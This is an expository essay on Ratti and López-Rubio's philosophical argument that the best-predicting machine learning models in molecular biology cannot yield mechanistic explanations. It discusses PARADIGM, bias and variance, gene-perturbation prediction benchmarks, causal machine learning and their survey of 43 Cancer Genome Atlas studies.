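# Ratti and López-Rubio on mechanistic models and the explanatory limits of machine learning

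## How biologists explain, with the example of bacterial defence against viruses

Molecular biology studies living things at the level of large molecules such as DNA and proteins. Molecular biologists usually explain a phenomenon by describing its mechanism, the entities and activities organised so that together they produce it. Around 2000, a group of philosophers known as the "new mechanists" tried to define mechanisms and work out when describing one explains something. They worked largely from case histories in biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), they produced numerous competing definitions before many of the group settled on a minimal one close to the definition above.

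Biologists have meanwhile taken up machine learning. A machine-learning program learns a relation between inputs and outputs from past examples, then computes the unknown output for a new input. In this field, "prediction" means only this computation. Emanuele Ratti, a philosopher of science, and Ezequiel López-Rubio, who works in computer science and philosophy, asked in two joint papers whether models made this way can also explain. They wrote the first, *Mechanistic Models and the Explanatory Limits of Machine Learning* (2018), for a meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association in Seattle. The journal *Synthese* published the second, *Data Science and Molecular Biology*, online in 2019 and in print in 2021.

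Ratti and López-Rubio argue that machine learning models cannot provide mechanistic explanations, at least when they are the models that predict best. Those models improve as they take in more components, but no biologist can use a model with a great many components in the way mechanistic explanation requires. The first paper applies this reasoning to PARADIGM, an algorithm from cancer research, and the second to 43 cancer genome studies. Both papers begin with how biologists explain things without machine learning.

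### Two enzymes and a recipe

Ratti and López-Rubio's running example is restriction, a defence that some bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms) have against viruses. A virus that attacks bacteria, called a phage, gets its DNA into the cell. The cell makes a restriction enzyme, a protein that recognises particular DNA sequences and cuts the molecule there. The phage's DNA contains those sequences, so the enzyme destroys it. The cell's own DNA contains them too, and the enzyme would also cut it if a second protein, the modification enzyme, did not protect it. The modification enzyme methylates the cell's DNA at those sequences, meaning that it attaches a small chemical group to them, and this stops the restriction enzyme from cutting there.

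A description like this is a mechanistic model. Biologists often draw one as a diagram, with boxes for genes and proteins and arrows for what they do to one another. Anyone who understands the description can work out in their head what would happen if part of the mechanism changed. For example, if an experimenter stops the cell from making the modification enzyme, the cell's DNA loses its protection, and the restriction enzyme cuts it up along with the phage's.

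Biologists rarely start with such a complete explanation. In Ratti and López-Rubio's version of the case, they might first notice that certain bacteria produce two enzymes when phages fail to grow in them. This gives them a how-possibly model, a provisional account in which the enzymes are somehow involved in the defence. The model identifies the entities involved (a step philosophers call localization) but not how they produce the effect. The experimenter then stimulates or inhibits each enzyme and observes what happens to the phage and the host, gradually working out what each enzyme does.

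Such experiments are build-it tests, a term Ratti and López-Rubio borrow from the philosophers Carl Craver and Lindley Darden. The idea is that a mechanistic model is like a recipe. It lists ingredients and what to do with them, and a cook who follows it should end up with a cake. In a build-it test, the biologist changes a part of the system as the model suggests and sees whether the predicted effect follows. If it does, the result counts in favour of the model. Biologists also use these tests to complete unfinished models.

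All this requires a model that the biologist can use, and Ratti and López-Rubio draw on the philosopher Henk de Regt to define one. De Regt calls a theory intelligible when it has qualities that help scientists use it to construct models, and he later extended the idea to models themselves. Ratti and López-Rubio adapt it to models alone, and call a mechanistic model intelligible if its user can plan build-it tests with it. They also accept general outlines, such as a diagram of how some transcription factor acts on some gene, provided a biologist can fill in the particular gene and factor.

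Intelligibility in this sense depends on the user as well as the model, and it comes in degrees. The restriction model is highly intelligible because a reader can immediately see the consequences of changing one step. As a model becomes more detailed, it is harder to anticipate how changing one step will affect all the others.

### The claim about size

Ratti and López-Rubio argue that biologists can turn a how-possibly model into an explanation only if the model is intelligible, and that complex models are not intelligible. A model's complexity here is the number of entities and activities it contains, which the later paper calls its size. It follows that very large models cannot become explanations.

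The first two claims are equivalent because each is the contrapositive of the other, just as "if it has rained, the street is wet" is equivalent to "if the street is not wet, it has not rained". Within Ratti and López-Rubio's framework, this claim is close to true by definition. They hold that a how-possibly model becomes an explanation through build-it tests, and they define an intelligible model as one that supports such tests. Someone could still object that biologists sometimes reach an explanation by another route, but the argument depends almost entirely on the remaining claim, the one about size.

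Ratti and López-Rubio put no number on that claim. Intelligibility and size both vary by degree, so there ought to be some region where models stop being usable, but they say only that its location is an empirical question. They also accept that a very large model can be useful in the lab. In their *Synthese* article, they consider a network of protein interactions. Network analysis picks out the hubs, the proteins with the most connections, and a biologist can predict that knocking one out will disrupt the whole network, then confirm this by experiment. They deny that this brings anyone nearer to a mechanistic explanation, because the prediction is so general and nobody can trace the causal story that connects all the entities. This seems fair, but the knockout is still an intervention derived from a large model, and it differs from a build-it test in how precise it is.

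### Pulleys, students and working memory

To explain why biologists struggle to understand large models, Ratti and López-Rubio draw mostly on the work of Mary Hegarty, a psychologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. She studies how people infer the motion of a machine from a still diagram, which she calls mental animation. Her work is relevant because biologists also reason from diagrams about what one part will do to the next.

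Hegarty and Sims (1994), in *Individual differences in mental animation during mechanical reasoning*, showed 33 undergraduates drawings of two pulley systems and asked them to judge sentences about the systems true or false. Some sentences described the fixed layout ("The lower pulley is attached to the weight"). Others described what moves, and how, when someone pulls the free end of the rope. The experimenters chose students who had scored either high or low on a paper-folding test, a standard measure of the ability to visualise objects in space.

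On the sentences about motion, the 17 low scorers made more errors the further a part was from the pulled end of the rope. For the first pulley system, their error rate was 2% for parts at the beginning of the causal chain, 8% in the middle and 42% at the end, where guessing on a true-or-false question would give 50%. For the second system, the rates were 2%, 22% and 31%. The 16 high scorers made errors less than 3% of the time overall, with no significant increase along the chain. Both groups took longer on later parts, from about 7 seconds for the first to about 11 for the last. Hegarty and Sims concluded that everyone mentally animates the parts one at a time, in causal order, and that the groups differ in how accurately they do it. Eye-tracking studies are consistent with this conclusion. Hegarty reports in her 2004 review, *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation*, that people asked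 about one pulley look at that pulley and the parts before it in the chain, but not at the parts after it.

Ratti and López-Rubio take from this work the idea that inferences about earlier components degrade as a person reasons through a diagram. The sentence they quote in support comes from Hegarty's *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning* and describes a computer simulation. Hegarty had written a program that animates a simple two-pulley system part by part, using a memory with a fixed amount of "activation" to share among the items it holds. The program ran out of activation and stopped before the end when the memory had room for three items, but it finished when there was room for four. It also finished with room for three once Hegarty added rules for discarding parts it no longer needed.

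The simulation, like the students, fails on the later parts. Earlier parts did fade in the four-item version, but this did no harm, because a pulley system is a chain and the program needs only the motion of one part to work out the motion of the next. Biological networks often contain feedback, where a late component acts back on an early one, so forgetting the early ones would do more harm. Hegarty notes that people cannot animate every mechanical system piece by piece, and that problems of this kind draw especially heavily on spatial working memory. Ratti and López-Rubio could use this point, though it concerns how the parts of a model are connected more than how many there are.

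The laboratory task also differs from biologists' work. The students had seconds per question, worked alone and faced systems with a handful of parts, and even these were too easy to show where the limit lies for the better half. Biologists have months, along with notebooks, software and colleagues. Such aids matter. In a study Hegarty carried out with Kathryn Steinhoff, low scorers who made notes on the diagrams made fewer errors than those who did not, although only about half of the people allowed to make notes did so. People also find shortcuts. Hegarty recounts that people given a row of interlocking gears begin by imagining each gear turning, then notice that neighbours always turn in opposite directions, and from then on use that rule to solve long rows by counting. But Munoz Rubke and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the link between spatial skills and mechanical reasoning*, caution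 that rules which work for familiar systems can mislead in less intuitive ones.

Ratti and López-Rubio anticipate part of this. They accept that external displays and computer simulations raise the number of components a person can handle, but they think these aids stop helping with very large systems. A simulation may show that a complex model can produce the phenomenon and draw attention to certain aspects of it, but no person could predict how a change at one step would affect all the others, so the model remains unintelligible.

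This reply requires more than Ratti and López-Rubio's definition did. To plan a build-it test, a biologist needs to know what to change and what effect to look for. A simulation can supply both, one experiment at a time, without anyone holding the whole network in mind. If that is enough for intelligibility, large models can be intelligible. Otherwise, intelligibility has to mean something closer to seeing for oneself why the effect follows, and Ratti and López-Rubio would need to argue separately for this stricter standard. Hegarty's experiments cannot settle which standard is right, but they make it plausible that unaided people fail the stricter one even when models are fairly small.

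### Whether an explanation needs someone to grasp it

A philosopher might object that this psychology has no bearing on explanation. On this view, whatever produces a tumour explains it, whether or not anyone can understand how. A model could then contain the explanation even if it were too large for anyone to grasp, much as a proof can still be a proof if it is too long to read.

In the *Synthese* article, López-Rubio and Ratti consider the objection and reject it. They argue that an explanation is a product of the cognitive abilities of the agent who constructs it, not something hidden in the data or in a how-possibly model until someone discovers it. On their view, if no agent can construct an explanation, none exists. Philosophers call this an epistemic conception of explanation, in contrast to the "ontic" conception, on which explanations are part of the world.

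The choice is awkward for them because they rely a good deal on Craver, the best-known defender of the ontic side. Both of their papers quote a remark from Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) that a complete description of a mechanism would be "utterly unilluminating to human beings". They read it as an early hint of their own thesis that models which are too complex do not explain. In context the remark is more limited. Craver is describing one end of a scale from rough sketches to ideally complete descriptions, and he compares the complete end to an ideal text containing all the information relevant to what one wants explained. Such a text would be unwieldy because people can store and keep track of only so much, so scientists leave out whatever does not matter for their purpose. That purpose determines which question they are asking, but Craver insists that whether a detail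 is relevant to the question is as objective a fact as any other.

Craver distinguishes how-possibly from how-actually models in the same spirit. A how-actually model describes the real components, activities and organisation that produce the phenomenon, and this condition makes no reference to a reader. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver has denied in correspondence that more detail is always better and pointed out that scientists often omit details for good practical reasons. One can therefore accept everything he writes about unwieldy descriptions and still think that an enormous model explains, though not in a form people can use.

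López-Rubio and Ratti don't adopt that position, but they hardly argue against it. The difference between the two views may matter little to a working biologist, since an explanation that nobody can have is of little help in designing an experiment. But it does affect their thesis. On the ontic conception, they have found at most a limit on people, whereas on their own conception they have found a limit on explanation that depends on the explainer. An agent with a larger working memory could have explanations that human biologists lack.

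### Too many parameters

In August 2026, a group of modellers and philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026), raised a related worry in *Simulating is not always understanding*. They argued that complexity can obscure biology. They contend that this depends on whether a model has few enough free parameters (quantities that the modeller can adjust) for the available experiments to determine, and on whether anyone can see how those parameters produce the behaviour, not on the number of components.

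They illustrate this with the cell cycle in early frog embryos, which divide about every 40 minutes in a rhythm driven by the build-up and destruction of a protein called cyclin B. Gelens and colleagues compared two models of it. The detailed one has 5 variables and 13 free parameters. The minimal one replaces part of the network with a response curve that experimenters have measured directly, and keeps 3 free parameters. Both reproduce the rhythm. Gelens and colleagues then tested which combinations of cyclin production and destruction rates were compatible with a 40-minute period. About 85% were compatible in the detailed model, because adjusting the other 11 parameters could nearly always restore the fit, compared with about 2% in the minimal model. A good match to the observed period therefore barely narrows down the two rates in the detailed model, but narrows them considerably in the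 minimal one.

Only the minimal model has the measured curve built in, which might make the comparison look unfair. Gelens and colleagues reply that fitting the detailed model to the same curve would not determine its 11 parameters, because many different combinations of values produce that curve.

A biologist with a diagram can follow five variables, but a successful fit of the detailed model is weak evidence about the mechanism. Conversely, simulations of the cytoskeleton, the scaffolding inside a cell, can involve hundreds of thousands of filaments and motor proteins, yet Gelens and colleagues count them among the models that have taught biologists most. A handful of measurable parameters governs all those parts, so researchers can vary the parameters systematically and map what happens. López-Rubio and Ratti define a model's size as its number of elements, so these simulations count as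 enormous. In their *Synthese* article, they grant that a model with few variables can also be unintelligible if the relations among them are complicated enough, but they make no matching allowance for large models governed by simple rules.

The two groups also disagree about whether the problem is permanent. López-Rubio and Ratti hold that biologists who want the best performance from machine learning cannot, even in principle, reach a full mechanistic explanation. Gelens and colleagues, who mainly criticise whole-cell simulation, call their claim contingent. Modellers already have methods for reducing a large model to the few parameters that control its behaviour, but have so far seldom applied them to models of that size.

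## PARADIGM and the trade-off between prediction and explanation

The limits of human memory matter to this debate only if the machine-learning models that predict best are also large. Ratti and López-Rubio first used one program, PARADIGM, to argue that the best predictors are large. In *Synthese*, they added a general argument based on the statistics of prediction error.

One of López-Rubio and Ratti's examples of machine learning is a bank's decision on a mortgage application. The inputs include the applicant's income and the price of the house, and the output is whether to lend. A learning algorithm builds a model from a training set, which is one portion of the past cases, or samples. Researchers often build several models this way, compare them on a second portion, and test the best one on a third that they didn't use to choose it. The predictions don't have to be about the future.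 PARADIGM, for example, predicts the present state of molecules that nobody has measured.

López-Rubio and Ratti call a model a black box if it links inputs to outputs accurately without showing the causal relations between them. For example, a shop's model might give the probability that customers with certain characteristics will buy a product without showing the mental processes that lead them to buy it.

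### How PARADIGM works

Genetic changes in tumours vary from patient to patient, but changes in different genes often disturb the same pathway, a group of molecules that interact to carry out a process in the cell. In 2010, Vaske and colleagues published PARADIGM, a program that combines measurements from a patient with databases of known interactions to infer which pathways are disturbed in that patient's tumour.

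As Ratti and López-Rubio describe it, PARADIGM represents each pathway as a graph. The nodes are entities such as genes, proteins and protein complexes, and each is activated (+1), normal (0) or deactivated (−1). The links between them are positive or negative. An entity's "vote" on each entity it influences is its own state multiplied by the sign of the link. Two other types of link pass on only the highest or only the lowest state in a group of entities. The program combines the votes to get the expected state of each entity, then estimates the hidden states from the measured ones.

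In an invented pathway, protein A activates protein B, and B represses gene C. The lab has found that A is activated and C is deactivated, but it couldn't measure B. A's vote on B is +1 × +1 = +1, so B should be activated. B's vote on C would then be −1 × +1 = −1, which fits the lab's finding that C is deactivated.

The program works with probabilities because real entities do not always follow the votes. Suppose, for illustration, that an entity takes its expected state with probability 0.9 and each of the other two states with probability 0.05. Each possible state of B then gets a score:

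| State of B | Probability, given A | Probability that C is deactivated, given B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activated | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Normal | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Deactivated | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

Dividing 0.81 by the total of 0.815 gives a 99.4% probability that B is activated. If the lab had found C activated instead, the two measurements would conflict, and B would be equally likely to be activated or deactivated, at about 49% each.

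With three possible states each, three entities have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 joint states, and *n* entities have 3ⁿ. Ten entities have 59,049 and twenty have about 3.5 billion. No computer can check every combination for a large pathway, and Ratti and López-Rubio note that PARADIGM's method is not guaranteed to find the most likely one.

Researchers still use PARADIGM. Liu, Page and colleagues (2025) report in *MPAC* that early applications to breast cancer and glioblastoma, a brain cancer, found clinically relevant groups of patients, and that The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American sequencing project, adopted the program in its standard analysis. Liu and colleagues built a longer procedure around PARADIGM and applied it to 492 patients with head and neck cancer. Their network had 19,477 entities and 45,313 interactions, so the number of joint states has 9,293 digits. They identified seven proteins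 activated in all 11 members of one patient group. Patients with all seven activated tended to live longer. The same trend appeared in a separate set of 18 patients, but the set was too small for a statistically significant result.

Liu and colleagues also point out that nobody can measure PARADIGM's output in the lab. The number it gives for a protein expresses how much more likely activation is than repression, and doesn't correspond to the amount of the protein or to any particular chemical modification of it. So a biologist planning a build-it test would first have to decide what to change in the cell.

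### Whether PARADIGM improves with size

Ratti and López-Rubio's argument depends on PARADIGM performing better as its model grows, but they give no measurements to show that it does. They write that a larger model "might yield better predictions", and in the next sentence conclude that the algorithm will perform better the more components it has.

The invented pathway shows why this is plausible. With A alone, the probability that B is activated was 90%, and adding C raised it to 99.4%. But C helped because the lab had measured it. Adding an unmeasured fourth entity at the end of the chain would not change the estimate for B, and adding a mistaken link from a database could make it worse. Liu and colleagues report that PARADIGM alone missed a group of patients with altered immune pathways, which their own procedure found. None of the improvements they list enlarges the network. They set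 better thresholds for calling a gene activated, compared the results with those from randomly shuffled data, and discarded small disconnected pieces of network that might add more noise than information.

PARADIGM is also an odd example of a black box, since its nodes stand for known molecules and its links come from published biology. Ratti and López-Rubio stress in the 2018 paper that it infers no new interactions. In a footnote to the *Synthese* article, they write that it does learn the structure of the interactions, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier description. They contrast it there with Prediction Analysis of Microarrays, a program for classifying cancers from gene activity. That program fits their account of a black box much better, because it is not designed to represent biological structure.

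The 2018 paper attributes the unintelligibility of PARADIGM's models to their size, whereas the same footnote attributes it to the algorithm's inability to learn the specific mechanisms behind the interactions. These are separate problems, because a smaller model would still lack the mechanisms. The pathway of A, B and C, for example, is easy to keep in mind but doesn't show how A activates B.

### Bias, variance and the weather

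The *Synthese* argument does not depend on PARADIGM. It starts from a standard result about the expected squared error of a model's predictions:

expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

The irreducible error would remain even with a perfect model. Bias measures how far the model's predictions are from the truth on average, typically because the model is too simple. Variance measures how much the predictions would change if researchers trained the model on different samples. López-Rubio and Ratti call the second term bias, but in the standard formula it is bias squared.

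They illustrate the result with a forecaster who wants to predict tomorrow's midnight temperature everywhere on Earth from today's readings at all weather stations. The simplest model averages every reading and predicts that temperature for the whole planet. The prediction is far too warm for the poles and too cold for the deserts, so the bias is high, but the variance is low because one odd reading hardly affects the average. A second model divides the surface into 510 patches of about a million square kilometres each and averages the stations within each patch. A third uses 510,000 patches of about a thousand square kilometres each. Bias falls and variance rises as the patches get smaller.

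López-Rubio and Ratti give no figures for the variance, but invented ones can illustrate its size. If 10,000 stations were spread evenly over the Earth, with independent random errors of about 2 degrees in their readings, the average of *n* readings would have a typical error of 2/√*n* degrees. The error would be 0.02 degrees for the single patch and 0.45 degrees for each of the 510 patches, which would have about 20 stations each. In the third model, a patch with one station would have the full error of 2 degrees, and at least 98% of the patches would have no station.

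More data can reduce this variance. Suppose the forecaster instead predicts the temperature at one station by averaging its readings for the same date in past years. With more years on record, a single freak winter changes the average less. Researchers with enough samples can therefore use complex models, which have low bias, without the high variance that usually accompanies them. López-Rubio and Ratti add that the computing techniques for handling many samples also work for many input variables, so researchers typically add variables to improve their predictions further. Each extra variable makes the model larger and less intelligible. In systems complex enough to call for machine learning, better prediction therefore makes a mechanistic explanation less likely.

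Their medical example is osteoporosis. A model that predicts risk from age alone is easy to understand but crude. A better model has to include family history, body weight, smoking, medication and other factors, which interact in ways that are not obvious. López-Rubio and Ratti think mechanistic models in molecular biology resemble the age-only model because they leave out so much that their bias is very high. They expect mechanistic models to predict best only when the system is simple.

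### More samples and more variables

The weakest step in the argument is the move from more samples to more variables. López-Rubio and Ratti write that more training data "usually means more variables". But in cancer research, adding a sample might mean adding a patient, while adding a variable means measuring something else in every patient. In their own weather examples, all three models use the same stations, so the number of inputs never changes, and the extra years in the variation are extra samples. The model with 510,000 patches may also be no harder to understand than the one with 510, since every patch follows the same simple rule.

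In biological data sets, the number of cells and the number of genes do not rise together either. Li, You and colleagues (2026) compiled 25 data sets in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*. One covers 130,861 cells but 1,622 genes, while another covers 5,905 cells and 36,722 genes. López-Rubio and Ratti remark in a footnote that, in network models of molecular biology, the number of compounds the lab detects fixes the number of variables, so nobody can choose the model's size. In the 2018 paper, by contrast, the scientist decides how many entities to put into PARADIGM.

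The classic picture of bias and variance is also incomplete for very large neural networks. It implies that a model large enough to reproduce its training data exactly will predict new cases badly. Yet once a network has passed that size, its error on new cases can fall again as it grows, even without more samples, a pattern machine-learning researchers call double descent. This supports the view that very large models can predict well, but these networks grow by adding adjustable parameters, while the number of biological entities among the inputs can stay the same.

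López-Rubio and Ratti also state their conclusion in a weaker and a stronger form. They first call it "very unlikely" that anyone will turn a machine-learning model into a mechanistic explanation, and a few sentences later they write that researchers "cannot even in principle" obtain one. Their premises support at most the weaker claim, because intelligibility declines by degrees and larger data sets usually, but not always, bring more variables. To support the stronger claim, they would have to show that no accurate model of a complex system could ever be small enough to use.

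### Deep networks and simple sums

Several groups have recently measured whether larger models are better at predicting the effects of gene perturbation. In a perturbation experiment, biologists switch a gene off or turn it up and record how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. The model has to predict the result of an experiment that was not in its training data. The task is especially relevant here because anyone planning a build-it test needs the same kind of prediction.

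Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models. Five were foundation models, large networks pretrained on general data from many cells. One test used data from human leukaemia cells in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half. For comparison, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues predicted each pair's effect by adding the effects of its two genes. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this sum.

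Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested deep models on genes that were absent from the training perturbations, and none consistently beat a linear model, or even a prediction that always gave the average of the training results. They also found no difference in performance between the 4-layer and 33-layer versions of one foundation model, UCE. A linear model first trained on a separate set of perturbation experiments did consistently outperform the others, so relevant data helped more than model complexity.

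Later studies have mostly found the same, with some exceptions. Li and colleagues compared 13 methods and found that, for perturbations of two genes, adding the individual effects or fitting a linear model often worked better than deep learning when the training data included at least one of the genes. But a deep model called PerturbNet was clearly best at identifying which genes would change. For single-gene perturbations, its predicted list had an average overlap of 0.56 with the correct one. The choice of measure matters because most genes barely react to a weak perturbation, so a model can score well on overall gene activity by predicting almost no change.

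*How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) reports that a linear method called COMPASS outperformed three prominent deep models on cell lines absent from its training data. In *SCALE* (2026), enlarging a deep model from 184 million to 280 million parameters did not improve its performance, and most scores fell slightly. The researchers caution that results from two sizes of one model do not establish a general law.

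There is evidence that size helps on another task. *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics* (2026) noted that hardly anyone had studied how the training error of single-cell models depends on their size and the amount of data. Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog (2026), in *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation*, then found a regular mathematical relation between training error, model size and amount of data. Their model generates realistic gene activity for a given cell type, and they discuss predicting perturbations only as a possible later use. On perturbation prediction, the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out", since foundation models do better on some measures.

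Biologists who predict perturbations can therefore often choose a simple model without losing accuracy, contrary to what one would expect from the trade-off. Larger models may eventually predict better. But the simple models are no substitute for a mechanism. Someone who adds the effects of two genes may correctly predict what happens when both change, but learns nothing about how either gene produces its effect.

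### Machine learning that looks for causes

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, replies to López-Rubio and Ratti that some machine learning can produce explanations if its designers built it to find causes. He relies on the philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation, in which a scientist explains a phenomenon by identifying its causes and showing what would have happened if they had been different.

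Buijsman agrees that ordinary predictive models don't reliably identify causes. One such model gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. Patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital records, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Anyone who read the model causally would wrongly conclude that asthma itself lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

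Methods designed for causal inference have two steps. First, researchers construct a causal graph, in which an arrow from X to Y means that X influences Y. Machine learning can help by testing whether two variables are still related after accounting for others, or by scoring how well many candidate graphs fit the data. Second, researchers estimate how strong each influence is. In double machine learning, one model predicts the supposed cause from the other variables, and a second predicts the effect from them. Researchers then relate the first model's prediction errors to the second's, which removes the influence of the other variables. Buijsman cites a study that used this technique on oil spills and found that chemical dispersants slow the biological breakdown of oil in water with little salt and speed it up in saltier water.

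Learning the graph is the less reliable part. Buijsman describes a method by Kalainathan and colleagues in which neural networks generate data according to different candidate graphs, and another network compares how real the data look. In 100 runs on the same data, the method found one true arrow 54 times and reversed it 35 times. It found other true arrows in as few as 4 runs or as many as 92, and it included one false arrow in 95. It still outperformed many causal discovery methods that do not use neural networks. Without experiments, data often do not determine an arrow's direction.

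Researchers can also try to extract a causal graph from an ordinary predictive network after training. In one study that Buijsman discusses, Wu and colleagues examined how Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, determined whether a price fell within a given range. Causal models with at most two intermediate steps matched its behaviour in 85% of test cases. A very large network can therefore have a small, usable description, at least for a narrow task. But an extracted graph describes the network rather than the disease or other subject it was trained on, so a graph extracted from the pneumonia model would still show asthma lowering the risk of death. Buijsman therefore treats extracted graphs as starting points for experiments.

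López-Rubio and Ratti anticipated part of this reply. They accept that some methods can learn which variables cause which others, but deny that this amounts to an explanation, because a scientist still has to find the mechanism behind each connection. In the bacterial example, a causal graph might have an arrow from the modification enzyme to the survival of the cell's DNA. The arrow would be correct, but the graph would leave out methylation, the step that shows why the DNA survives. On Woodward's account the graph already explains something, whereas on the mechanists' account it is still a how-possibly model. A biologist could nevertheless use it to choose the next experiment, which would be to block the enzyme and check whether the cell's DNA gets cut.

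## What 43 cancer genome studies did with machine learning

If better prediction makes a mechanistic explanation less likely, biologists who rely on machine learning should publish few such explanations. López-Rubio and Ratti checked this against 43 papers from The Cancer Genome Atlas, the sequencing project that adopted PARADIGM.

The National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency, launched the Atlas in December 2005 with a three-year pilot costing $100 million (NIH 2005). The pilot covered brain, lung and ovarian cancer. Researchers eventually analysed 33 types of cancer, and the National Human Genome Research Institute, which ran the project with the National Cancer Institute, puts the total funding at over $300 million. For each patient, the researchers compared DNA from the tumour with DNA from healthy tissue to find the tumour's mutations. They then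 tried to distinguish the "drivers", mutations that help a cancer grow, from the many "passengers" that make no difference to it.

López-Rubio and Ratti chose the Atlas because it was one of the first large projects to combine sequencing with machine learning, and because other biologists use its studies as models for their own. López-Rubio and Ratti date the project from 2005 to 2016, though the National Cancer Institute's *TCGA Timeline and Milestones* lists new papers on single cancers until July 2018.

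### The survey

Of the 43 papers, 31 are the project's official studies of particular cancers, and 12 pool its data to compare different cancers. For each paper, López-Rubio and Ratti recorded its aim, the number of tumours analysed, the number of mutations or other genetic changes linked to the cancer, and which machine-learning algorithms were used for which tasks. The number of tumours depended largely on how common the cancer was. For example, a study of a rare kidney cancer covered 66 tumours, and one of breast cancer covered 817.

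| Type of study | Aim | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Particular cancers | Catalogue the mutations only | 6 |
| Particular cancers | Also place the mutated genes in known pathways | 10 |
| Particular cancers | Also sketch mechanisms for a few genes | 15 |
| Across cancers | Find typical patterns of mutation | 4 |
| Across cancers | Find abstract mechanisms that several cancers share | 6 |
| Across cancers | Develop algorithms | 2 |

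In a pathway analysis, researchers check by computer whether a mutated gene's supposed function fits a pathway that earlier work has found disturbed in cancer, but they don't work out exactly what the gene does there. In many of the studies, researchers also tested some genes in the lab to see whether they contributed to the disease.

López-Rubio and Ratti conclude that none of the 43 papers gives a "fully-fledged" mechanistic explanation, meaning a causal account of how a particular type of cancer develops. They think a lab test of one gene supplies only one part of a very complex explanation, and that researchers who concentrate on a few such genes are no longer trying to explain the tumour as a whole.

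### Sorting tumours without explaining them

López-Rubio and Ratti also argue that the Atlas's models were useful for purposes unrelated to explanation. Their main example is sorting tumours into classes. A clustering algorithm first groups tumours with similar genetic profiles, without predefined groups. A second algorithm then learns to assign new tumours to those groups.

Suppose a lab measures the activity of two genes in four tumours, on a scale from 0 to 10. Two tumours score (9, 1) and (8, 2), and the other two score (1, 9) and (2, 8). Plotted on a graph, the first two lie 1.4 units apart, and so do the last two, while every other pair is more than 8 units apart. A clustering algorithm therefore forms two groups, with centres at (8.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 8.5). A new patient's tumour scores (7, 3). It lies 2.1 units from the first centre and 7.8 from the second, so a simple classifier puts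 it in the first group. If patients in that group usually respond to a certain drug, the result is useful to a doctor, even if nobody knows what either gene does in the tumour.

Researchers did this on a larger scale with glioblastoma. *The Proneural Molecular Signature Is Enriched in Oligodendrogliomas* recounts how they clustered the Atlas's samples by gene activity, found four subtypes and identified 840 genes that distinguished them. The paper then applied the list to 176 brain tumours from another database and reported that the same four groups were easy to see. But groups found this way can depend on the sample. *Relevance of a TCGA-derived Glioblastoma Subtype Gene-Classifier among Patient Populations* later found that the 840 genes, which came from 200 tumours, did not reliably sort larger sets from the Atlas, and that the tumours formed three stable groups instead of four.

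The Atlas's researchers have since tried to make its subtypes usable for new patients. In *Classification of non-TCGA cancer samples to TCGA molecular subtypes*, Ellrott, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on five kinds of data, including mutations and gene activity, from 8,791 tumours belonging to 106 subtypes. For most cancers, performance levelled off at about ten features, each a single measurement such as the activity of one gene. For half of the 26 cancer groups, the best model using one kind of data did as well as models using all five.

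These results count against the premise that the best predictors need ever more variables. But the task may have been unusually easy, because the classifiers only had to reproduce groups that earlier researchers had defined. Combining several methods, which requires more features, also gave slightly better results for two of the four cancers on which Ellrott and colleagues tried it. Even their small models don't explain anything mechanistically. One of their best breast cancer models used nine features, few enough to keep in mind, and it still doesn't show how a tumour develops.

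In diagnosis, a doctor can likewise use how likely a type of tumour is, given a pattern of mutations, without knowing why the two are associated. López-Rubio and Ratti accept that many of these associations will turn out to be spurious or indirect.

The models can also suggest which genes to test in the lab, where following up a spurious association wastes an experiment. For *The Cancer Genome Atlas Project*, the philosopher Anya Plutynski interviewed several of the project's researchers. One told her about titin, a gene that early analyses kept flagging because it had mutations in every cancer. Titin turned out to be the largest gene, so random mutations were more likely to occur in it. The analysts learned to correct for gene size.

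### Why no study explained a cancer

The lack of full explanations is consistent with López-Rubio and Ratti's trade-off, as they say, but the project's aims would also lead one to expect it. NHGRI describes the Atlas's mission as cataloguing genomic changes, and the Atlas's director, Zenklusen, called the result a "parts list" for cancer in *The Cancer Genome Atlas*. The Atlas's *Program Overview* also mentions understanding how the changes interact to drive the disease, but a project can succeed in listing the parts without showing how they work together.

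The data also had gaps. Plutynski points out that the structure of the surrounding tissue affects how a cancer develops, and that the project's analyses did not include it. Even a biologist with unlimited working memory could not find a complete mechanism in data that omit some of its parts.

Researchers also struggled to tell which mutations mattered. Before the Atlas, they had expected about five to eight important mutations per cancer. One of the first leukaemia genomes they sequenced had more than 500 mutations present in all the tumour's cells, and the team thought they could not all be relevant. If the original estimate was roughly right, the genetic part of the mechanism may be fairly small, and the difficulty lay more in finding the relevant mutations (localization) than in keeping them all in mind.

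The survey's design makes it hard to choose between these explanations. López-Rubio and Ratti did the coding themselves, though they have posted it as a spreadsheet that others can check. They looked at one consortium and had no comparison group of cancer studies that didn't use machine learning, so perhaps hardly any single paper explains a whole type of cancer, whatever its methods. They also don't list predictive accuracy among the things they recorded, so the survey can't show whether explanations become rarer as predictions improve. The kidney cancer study with 66 tumours and the breast cancer study with 817 are both among the 15 that sketched mechanisms.

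Much also depends on the word "fully-fledged". Earlier in the article, López-Rubio and Ratti write that models can be more or less explanatory. By that standard, the 15 studies that sketched mechanisms, almost half of the studies of particular cancers, may have explained something.

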